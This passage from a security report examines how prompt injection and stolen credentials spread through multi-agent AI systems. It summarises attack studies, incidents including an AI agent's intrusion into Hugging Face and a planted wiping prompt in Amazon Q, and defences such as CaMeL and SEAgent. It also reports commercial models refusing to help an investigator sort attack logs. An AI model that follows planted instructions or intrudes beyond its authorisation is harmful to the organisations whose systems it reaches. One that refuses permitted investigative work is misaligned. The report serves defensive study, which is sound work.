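| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 218 seconds |

AGrail and the routing guard kept most final products clean mainly by preventing the agents from finishing. The averages also include the plainly stated claim, which seldom worked anyway. Excluding that claim lowers the fastest mode's average from 89 percent to about 86 percent. In that mode's worst setting, on LangGraph, the figure was 58 percent.

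Most of the filter's benefit came from blocking suspect claims. When the filter detected them but let them through, only 3.1 percent of final products were clean, against 2.2 percent with no defence. On LangGraph, the fastest mode cut the spread model's β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the claim fell from 80 to 18 percent. The team did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter.

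### Whether more agents mean more spread

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found at first that attacks succeeded less often against groups of agents than against single agents, although each extra agent might seem to give an attacker another way in. It tested two published attacks with three older models, GPT-4o, Qwen-VL-Max and Doubao-vision-pro. The attacks succeeded in 37 to 77 percent of cases against single agents, but never against three multi-agent systems, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. In LangManus, one attack misled the agent that browses the web, but the harmful instruction went no further.

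The comparison between single agents and groups is inexact because the criteria for failure differed. A single agent failed if it clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while a group failed only if it did something harmful, such as deleting a file.

Division of labour had stopped attacks designed for one agent, but it was not a dependable boundary. The same researchers designed an attack that first works out how the agents are connected and then adapts to that layout. Starting from outside content, it succeeded in 40 to 78 percent of cases on the same three systems, this time with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It succeeded in 85 percent of cases on two real applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents.

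In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), one stubborn and persuasive agent could win over a whole group of agents, but adding honest agents made this harder. The paper describes such groups with a model that sociologists use for human opinion. At each step, an agent's belief is a weighted mixture of its starting view, its current view and its neighbours' views. The model closely matched the agents' behaviour in experiments with star-shaped and fully connected groups.

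A simplified case shows when dilution works. Suppose one attacker never changes its mind, and *n* honest agents start out rejecting its claim. Each gives weight γ to its starting view and divides the rest equally among all the others. The honest agents' belief in the false claim then settles at

b = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ(n − 1))

With γ at 0.3, three honest agents end up at 0.44 and nine at 0.21. With γ at 0, they end up at 1 however many there are. Adding honest agents helps only if they keep some attachment to what they knew before the discussion. It helps less if their views have a common origin, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents with the same model, prompt or poisoned source are not independent witnesses.

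The epidemic model in *From Spark to Fire* cannot show this dilution, because honest neighbours have no effect in its formula. Which model fits better probably depends on the task, since agents that debate an answer can outvote a false claim, while agents in a production line mostly build on whatever they receive.

The attacker's position also matters more than the number of agents. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) reports that a coordinator that does the planning can limit a bad worker's influence, unless the coordinator itself is compromised. The gap between hubs and workers in Xie and colleagues' tests is consistent with this finding.

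Consulting more agents is only a partial remedy. In TrustFork, orchestrators that consulted all four subagents adopted unsafe advice 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for those free to choose how many to ask. The risk also spread in fewer tasks, but the share fell by only five percentage points, and it rose slightly for two of the eight orchestrators. The extra answers included more support for the risky advice as well as more objections to it.

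### False statements and unauthorised actions

A false statement spreads whenever one agent repeats or relies on what another wrote. An unauthorised action also requires an agent that has permission to run the necessary tool and runs it. Five of the shop's agents could repeat the false claim that the kettle was returned, but the shop would lose no money until a worker paid the refund.

The experiments measured different parts of this sequence. The codeword test measured repetition, and Abedini and colleagues measured belief. Liang and colleagues measured the first and last steps. The agent exposed to outside content passed on the attacker's instruction in 56 to 94 percent of cases, and the attack produced the intended action in 40 to 78 percent.

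A layout that spreads text widely may still be one in which harmful actions succeed less often. The codeword reached 98 percent of agents when all agents read one another's messages. Averaged over Liang and colleagues' three systems and three models, harmful actions succeeded least often in the fully connected layout, at 48 percent, and most often in the star, at 61 percent. The two tests used different models and attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

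In TrustFork, a subagent carried out the dangerous action in 42.6 percent of tasks when the orchestrator adopted an unsafe recommendation, compared with 12.2 percent when it did not. More than half of the bad decisions therefore never led to the dangerous action. A permission check just before a tool runs could stop some of the rest, but it would not stop a permitted payment based on a false report. Once the action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases.

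## What reported intrusions show

Reports of real intrusions record the routes attackers took through systems that companies were running. They contain few measurements of how often an attack succeeds, which laboratory experiments provide for starting points the researchers chose.

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 involved AI companies or products. In July 2025, someone inserted a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding assistant, but it never ran. In August 2025, a thief used keys belonging to a sales chat agent to copy other companies' customer records. In July 2026, an intruder spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. In October 2026, an outside security company entered Anthropic's business systems in a test that reached live systems and real data.

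### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that passed through four kinds of component:

1. *A processing worker.* The company's workers process datasets automatically. A malicious dataset made one of them run the intruder's code.
2. *The worker's host.* The intruder gained control of the node, the machine that the worker ran on.
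3. *Credentials.* From the node, the intruder collected credentials for the company's cloud services and its clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system.
4. *Several internal clusters.* The intruder moved into these over a weekend.

The worker ran in a container, but the intruder still reached the host. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a configuration error had given one shared account administrator rights in several clusters. The intruder therefore did not need to find a new weakness in each one.

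The intrusion began when an ordinary dataset loader mishandled harmful data, and it spread through the access that compromised components had. It didn't require any language model at Hugging Face to treat a false statement as true. The case is therefore good evidence about workers, hosts and shared accounts, which many agent deployments also have, but it is weak evidence about memory or messages between agents.

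The intruder was itself an AI agent system. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI models, which OpenAI was evaluating at the time.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to examine. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds, too fast for a person to review each one as it happened. The count does not measure damage, and it includes actions on other organisations' systems before the intruder reached Hugging Face.

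Hugging Face used its own AI agents to sort through the log in hours, a job that would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process real attack commands, even for an investigator. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

### What the intruder read and what it changed

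In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It had also found its container images and published software packages to be clean. But it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

According to the later timeline, the intruder had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the cybersecurity tests OpenAI was running. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face at first described that connection more firmly, then softened its wording. The only customer records the intruder read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

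The intruder could have affected much more than the five datasets. It had also obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, which could have let it alter software that users later installed. According to noze, a review found no unauthorised changes. The recorded damage was much smaller than it could have been, partly because of what the intruder chose to do.

These findings come mainly from the victim, with help from outside forensic specialists. The claim that nobody altered the published software is probably the most reliable, because investigators can compare each package with a known good copy. Proving that an intruder did not read something is harder, because it depends on complete logs.

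Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the dataset run code, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It also revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. Someone with a stolen credential can use it from another machine, so rebuilding the nodes would not have been enough on its own. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, tightened the rules on what its clusters may run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes, any day of the week.

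### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

After reaching Hugging Face, the compromise stayed mostly within that company. In the Salesloft case, a compromise spread in the same way between companies that had agreed to trust one another.

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that handles sales enquiries. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers. Such a connection uses an OAuth token, which lets one program use an account at another service without the password.

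An attacker stole these tokens and used them from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat researchers. The attacker needed no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were genuine and Salesforce accepted them as if Drift were using them.

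Larsen, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", and Google gave The Hacker News (2025) the same figure. The number with confirmed losses could be lower. The Hacker News also reported that investigators considered the campaign opportunistic. A company could apparently become a victim just by connecting Drift to its records, however well it protected its own passwords.

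The attacker probably wanted credentials more than the customer records themselves. Larsen and colleagues reached that conclusion, and saw the attacker looking for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, which Salesforce then stores as ordinary text. Each secret could have given access to another system. The attacker may not have used the secrets it found, and the researchers told the affected companies to investigate whether anyone had.

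Salesloft at first indicated that the campaign had affected only customers who used Salesforce. On 28 August, however, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read other accounts in the same organisation. Google still advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

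Like the Hugging Face intrusion, the Drift intrusion spread through access. The attacker did not have to deceive the chat agent's model, because the tokens worked without it. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, a low-risk tool became dangerous because of the powers of the agent that used it. Drift is a real example of a similar problem, since a program that answered sales enquiries also held keys to companies' customer records.

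Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. These steps cut off the attacker's access to Salesforce through Drift for every customer at once, but each company still had to search its own records for secrets the attacker had already copied and replace them. The attacker had deleted some traces of the searches but not the underlying logs, so companies could still check what data the attacker had taken.

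### The Amazon Q attack that failed

In July 2025, an attacker tried to use Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, against the developers who had installed it. The assistant runs as an extension to their code editor.

The first steps of the attack succeeded. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a token in the extension's build system that had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The build system then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon distributed to users.

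*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) explains that the added material was a prompt for wiping data. The attack was therefore meant to switch from spreading through access to spreading through content. The attacker gained access to the repository, but the final damage would have come when the assistant followed an instruction planted in its own software. Signing the release would not have exposed the change, because the prompt was already in the code when Amazon built it.

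AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. No safeguard was responsible for this. The case is evidence that one excessive permission can let an attacker put text into an official release, but it doesn't show what the assistant would have done with that text. In laboratory tests, some models nearly always ignored planted instructions and others usually followed them.

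According to Johnivan, some people speculated that a working prompt might have put one million developers at risk. That figure estimates the number of people who used the product, not the number of machines the prompt would have wiped.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0, but copies already installed still contained the inactive code. AWS had to ask those users, and anyone who had built another product from the extension, to update. Revoking a token stops its use everywhere at once but doesn't remove altered content, which remains until somebody replaces each copy.

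### Two accounts of the entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, the start-up Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in the company's bug-bounty programme, through which outsiders can report security flaws. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the United States government. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft findings.

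Cathedral says its AI agents found a way in in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in business software from another supplier, which Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. From there they reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral argues that ordinary office software can endanger even the most technically advanced organisations and that American companies should take this as a warning.

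Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as more limited. It says the agents reached parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It says they did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12-hour figure may therefore cover only the successful attempt.

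The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accuses it of breaking some of the programme's rules and of not truthfully reporting everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral's report does not fully record how far the agents went.

Anthropic says its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It also says, in a statement quoted in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), that it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, and that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Anthropic switched the software off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

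Each company has an interest in its own version of events, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has a reputation for security to defend. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. He considered the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he called connected third-party software a problem for everyone.

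The two accounts agree on the points that matter most for lateral movement, namely that the agents got in through software already connected to Anthropic's systems and that the compromise spread through access. Neither account suggests that anyone deceived one of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic is right that the code and weights stayed out of reach, some internal boundary probably held. But Cathedral has not named the software, so outsiders cannot trace the route or check which boundary held.

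### How one study codes 36 published attacks

The cases above mostly involved stolen or excessive permissions. A separate group of published attacks begins with prompt injection, and Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, examined 36 of these from February 2023 to January 2026. They call such attacks "promptware", meaning text that makes a language model behave like malicious software. They coded each one according to which of seven stages it included:

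1. *Initial access:* the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. *Privilege escalation:* the text gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions.
3. *Reconnaissance:* the text makes the model find out what data and tools are within reach.
4. *Persistence:* the text survives into later sessions, for instance in memory.
5. *Command and control:* the attacker can keep sending new instructions.
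6. *Lateral movement:* the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. *Actions on objective:* the attack does what it was meant to do, such as stealing data.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Morris II, a self-copying email attack that researchers demonstrated in 2024, had five stages. An email carried the attack's text into an email assistant, and a role-playing trick got the assistant to obey it. The text remained in the store of old emails, copied itself into outgoing messages and caused the assistant to leak data.

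| Period | Attacks | Included lateral movement | Included four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 11 | 22 |

Eleven of the 36 attacks (31 percent) included lateral movement, and none had more than five stages. The paper gives inconsistent counts for the last column, attacks with four or more stages. The count is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but the coding of the individual attacks adds up to 22.

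Only eight of the 21 most recent attacks included lateral movement, so Brodt and colleagues overstate their results when they say it has become a standard component of these attacks. The share of attacks that included it has also risen only slightly since 2024. If two more of the 12 attacks from that year had included it, the share would have been higher in 2024 than afterwards.

The eleven attacks spread in different ways:

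| Route | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own permissions | 4 | A calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate devices in the home |
| Text that copies itself into messages | 2 | Morris II spread between email assistants |
| From one agent to another | 1 | A web page, PDF or email spread an instruction through a group of agents |
| From one application to another | 1 | A post on GitHub gave an attacker access to a user's Gmail through an AI browser |
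| Along a chain of work | 1 | A Jira work ticket made a coding assistant leak credentials |
| Through shared or published code | 2 | A post on GitHub made a coding assistant add a hidden weakness to software |

The four attacks in the first row are the most doubtful cases of lateral movement. In these, the agent acted as a confused deputy, for example by starting another application on the same device. Some security teams would not count them unless the attacker gained control of the second application. Without these four, the total falls to seven of 36.

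In all eleven cases that Brodt and colleagues list, the attack entered through content, and in most it also spread that way. This follows from their definition, which requires an attack to start with a prompt and excludes traditional software exploits. Intrusions like those at Hugging Face and Salesloft do not qualify, so the list cannot show whether attackers spread through content more often than through access.

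The study also lists researchers' demonstrations alongside real losses. The attacks that included lateral movement all appear to be demonstrations. Many worked on widely used products, so the weaknesses were real, but the researchers did not necessarily face a company's full defences. In the case that Brodt and colleagues describe as the first real financial loss, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into transferring $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That attack had three stages and no lateral movement.

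### Why published cases cannot give a rate

The 31 percent figure describes 36 prominent cases that Brodt and colleagues selected, so it can't be read as the share of all prompt injections that spread beyond the first agent. Calculating that share would require a count of all prompt injections, including those that failed or went no further. An attack that spreads is also more likely to become prominent. Suppose 100 injections succeeded and 20 of them spread. If researchers published 15 of those 20 but only 15 of the other 80, half of the published cases would involve spread, although the true rate was one in five.

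The number of compromised organisations has the same limitation. Google counted more than 700, but calculating the share of customers affected would also require the total number of companies that used Drift. Even that share would describe only one supplier's failure, not the chance that a stolen token leads to another company's data. That chance also depends on how many other token thefts did not expose another company's data.

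The answer also depends on what is counted. The Salesloft theft is one incident if we count stolen sets of tokens, but several hundred if we count affected companies. Counted by company, it would outweigh all the other cases here combined. The 700 companies are also not independent observations, because the same weakness exposed them all.

Analysts also disagree about how to classify incidents. In the Amazon Q attack, malicious text reached users but did no harm, so whether the attack succeeded depends on whether success means reaching users or causing harm. The entry into Anthropic was a real breach of live systems but also a security test, so analysts might differ on whether to count it as an intrusion. Brodt and colleagues' list omits Amazon Q, although that attack planted a prompt in a widely used product during the period they studied.

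Many intrusions go unreported because nobody notices them. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. None of the three had detected the activity, The Record reported. The cases became public only because Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's incident and published what it found, which an ordinary attacker would have no reason to do.

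Undetected cases probably also distort the comparison between access and content. Someone who uses a stolen token may connect from an unfamiliar address or export an unusual amount of data, and either can trigger an alarm. When an agent acts on a false report, the logs may show only an authorised program doing a permitted job. Access carried the compromise in three of the four cases described here, but that count may be high partly because investigators can detect misused access more easily.

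## Tests of isolation, access control and recovery

The intruders in the Hugging Face and Salesloft cases used credentials that worked in many places and kept working until somebody revoked them. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend several controls that limit this kind of spread. Researchers have also built defences for cases where an agent misuses a valid permission because of something it has read, a problem that better credentials don't solve.

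### Five controls in the joint guidance

Operators should give each agent a separate identity with its own keys. They should also keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.

A credential should expire when the job it was issued for ends. An attacker who steals it can then use it only until that point, unless they can also request new credentials.

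A central service should check an agent's permissions each time the agent makes a request, so that no agent can rely on an old approval.

*Segmentation.* Operators should put high-risk agents in separate domains and strictly control the hand-offs between them.

Deployments should keep logs that agents cannot write to, and a person should approve any request to delete logs. This would have stopped the agencies' update agent from deleting the firewall logs.

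All five are established practice in ordinary computer security, and the guidance lists some of them, such as expiring credentials, as prerequisites for deploying agents at all. It doesn't report trials of any of them. The evidence from agent deployments is uneven:

| Control | Evidence involving agents |
|---|---|
| Separate identity | In Laws and colleagues' tests, signed records helped an auditor identify the agent that had tampered with a task |
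| Short-lived credentials | Indirect: the Salesloft thief used stolen tokens for at least ten days |
| Check at each call | Direct tests of several systems, including the two described below |
| Segmentation | Partial: a network allowlist stopped all 30 attempted leaks in Lan and colleagues' test |
| Protected logs | Indirect: the Salesloft thief could not delete the underlying logs, so companies could still see what data had gone |

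### A policy check before each tool call

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules determine what each program may do and programs cannot override them.

The researchers model a deployment as users, agents, tools and document databases that exchange requests, results and messages. For a request *q*, they define T_q as the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. Any tool call or message outside T_q counts as privilege escalation. Nobody can list T_q in advance for every request, so SEAgent relies on rules about where information has come from. It works in four steps:

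1. *Label the parts.* Each tool gets five labels, which cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, how far to trust its output, and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases get fewer labels. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.
2. *Record the flow.* SEAgent draws a graph that begins with the user and the first agent. It adds an arrow for every tool call, result, retrieved document and message between agents.
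3. *Check the path.* Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. Each policy describes a path and a condition on the labels, and then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. The first match decides, and a call that matches no policy goes ahead.
4. *Clear the context.* At the end of each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working context. A memory module can bring back earlier entries, along with a record of their origin.

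One policy in the tests denies any sensitive write or execute operation that follows from an untrusted external tool's output. At the shop, this would block any refund based on the courier's tracking report, whether the report was true or false. The shop could label the courier as trusted, but the policy would then allow refunds based on false reports too.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the main tests. One test used AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and email while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. These attacks succeeded 39.1 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8 percent of the time against one protected by IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. On another benchmark, attacks through poisoned document databases succeeded 50 to 80 percent of the time without a defence and never with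 SEAgent.

The evidence on spread between agents comes from a single case study, in which an untrusted search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traced the request to its source and blocked it.

Ji and colleagues measured task completion on a different benchmark, API-Bank. The table shows the share of correct tool calls, first for requests rewritten to fit a single round and then for conversations that used SEAgent's memory module.

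| Tools needed | Single round: no defence | Single round: SEAgent | Conversation: no defence | Conversation: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

The paper calls the overall loss in conversations modest, from 73.0 to 68.3 percent, but two-tool tasks lost 24 points. Because the attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish under the policies that stopped the attacks.

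SEAgent wrongly blocked two of the single-round tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so trusting it would reopen a route for attackers.

The policy check added 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. The measured runs used unlabelled tools and did not enforce the policies, so a full set of rules might take longer. The memory module raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. In longer multi-agent conversations, SEAgent used 32 to 39 percent fewer tokens than the baseline and took about as long.

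SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier. A malicious tool that shares the agent's permissions could read files or open connections without making any call that SEAgent would check.

### Planning before reading untrusted data

SEAgent lets the model read everything and checks the action that results. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the design extends Willison's own earlier proposal for using two models:

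1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs, such as an address. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which sources.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy on whether those values may be used there.

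Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to send a returns label to the address in a customer's latest email. The plan is to fetch the email, extract the address and send the label. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step that sends the payroll file, but it can supply a different address. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch this, for example by requiring the employee to approve an unfamiliar address.

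CaMeL's protection depends on someone having written the right policy. Ji and colleagues showed how it can fail in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked a CaMeL agent to grant door access to a daughter using the ID in a recent message. The message contained an attacker's ID, and the agent followed its original plan and let the attacker in.

A plan can also contain a choice, such as paying a refund only if the courier reports a return. A false report then leads to a refund without changing the plan. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because separating planning from data can stop text from becoming a new instruction but doesn't establish whether the text is true.

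### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL agents complete vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early figure of 67 percent on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance as comparable with and without CaMeL, but later tests found that CaMeL reduced it substantially.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. They used no data policies, so the comparison mainly shows how much planning in advance reduces task completion. With CaMeL, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when a result is unexpected,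 and can only follow branches it has already written.

Policies further reduce the number of tasks completed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL and its own system, ELBA, on 21 AgentDojo tasks that involve the messaging service Slack. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
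|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the full AgentDojo benchmark. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The adaptation may explain part of the gap.

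Turning the policies off can be unsafe. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off, and none succeeded with them on. The planning model can also undo the separation. When a user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a file, the model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions it contained. An attacker could use that loop if no policies were in force.

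Someone must also write and maintain the policies. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's acknowledgement of this burden, and warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to approve everything. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose letting agents read low-risk data freely, requiring confirmation before they change the user's own files, and reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

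Other defences need similar upkeep. *Bounded Agents* needed a separate set of action categories, restrictions and keywords for each group of tasks to run its checks on AgentDojo. *The Same Zero* (2026) found that one of its own approved-list checks had never run for email tools. The check seemed to work because it raised no false alarms, but it had provided no protection. Operators could find such faults by regularly confirming that each rule blocks a harmless test case.

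The same paper shows why a defence should be judged on task completion as well as attack success. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a filter that restricts which tools an agent may use cut successful attacks from 4.3 percent to zero, but task completion fell from 86.6 to 25.0 percent. One of the paper's own defences let 0.5 percent of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 79.7 percent.

CaMeL also takes more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the adapted version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Some attacks with altered images still got past the strongest checks the researchers added.

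### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, also tested whether protecting each agent separately protects the whole group. In one experiment, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

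All three agents used CaMeL, and neither the database agent nor the orchestrator departed from its plan. The failure occurred when the orchestrator's request made untrusted text part of the notification agent's instructions. The paper calls this boundary laundering.

It also proves that if agents can pass tool results to one another in ordinary requests, then in any group of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, some user request lets outside data shape another agent's plan. Protecting each agent separately does not prevent this.

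The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values travel separately, with a record of their origin, and never reach the receiving agent's planning model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 runs per model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
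|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Separate protection already stopped nearly all attacks, so the improvement from multi-CaMeL comes from about nine runs. But the attacks in those runs all used boundary laundering, the route that multi-CaMeL closes. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

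The design covers orchestrators that call other agents directly, but not message queues or shared state, which the researchers leave to future work. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can treat a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds rules that cover a whole run. CaMeL's policies apply to one moment at a time, so they cannot easily require that every refund eventually appear in the shop's accounts.

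### Tracing a compromise backwards

When prevention fails, investigators need to know where the compromise began and what else it affected. An ordinary log may show that an agent deleted a file without showing whether a user, a retrieved document or an old note in memory prompted the deletion. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record called Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials".

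Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. The static layer lists parts that persist, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer records inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Arrows show when one part influenced, called or wrote to another, including messages between agents. Labels record details such as a message's source and whether the receiver authenticated it.

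An audit rule has four parts:

R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

The audit starts at a suspicious point, v_entry. It follows the arrows backwards along P_back to find the origin, then forwards along P_fwd to find the effects. The system reports a violation only if the path meets the conditions in C, such as an untrusted origin and a harmful result.

Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM as a plugin for OpenClaw and reproduced four attacks. In one, an attacker persuaded an agent to save a deletion command in memory as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its workspace. The Agent-BOM audit began at the deletion and traced the command back through the agent's reasoning and memory to the outside input in the earlier session.

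The other three cases involved a weather skill that stole local data, an altered message that misdirected two agents in turn, and a malicious agent that got another agent to send email without the user's approval. Agent-BOM reconstructed the sequence of events in each case.

These cases show that the record can link events across sessions and agents when the plugin captures the necessary steps. They don't show how often an audit would find an unknown attack or flag a harmless agent, because the researchers chose the attacks and report no detection or false-alarm rates. Some conditions also require judgement, such as whether an agent's goal has drifted from the user's request.

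Agent-BOM doesn't block anything, and it assumes that attackers cannot alter its records, the operating system or the containers. An intruder who controlled the host could break that assumption. Keeping logs beyond the agents' reach, as the agencies advise, would help only if the intruder also could not reach the program that collects them.

### An order for recovery

The joint guidance advises organisations to test procedures for containing and recovering from a compromise, and to keep earlier versions of agents so they can restore a known good one. It doesn't give a detailed sequence of steps, so the order below is based on how a compromise can return. Some steps have stronger evidence than others.

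| Step | Reason for its place in the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the affected parts and pause the workers | An intruder who is still connected could steal the new credentials | Experimental: Zhan and colleagues' software blocked faulty device commands after an alert |
| 2. Revoke and replace credentials | A rebuilt machine is still exposed if the old password works | From an incident: revoking Drift's tokens cut off access to Salesforce through Drift |
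| 3. Rebuild from clean copies | Hidden changes may survive on the old machine | From practice: Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes |
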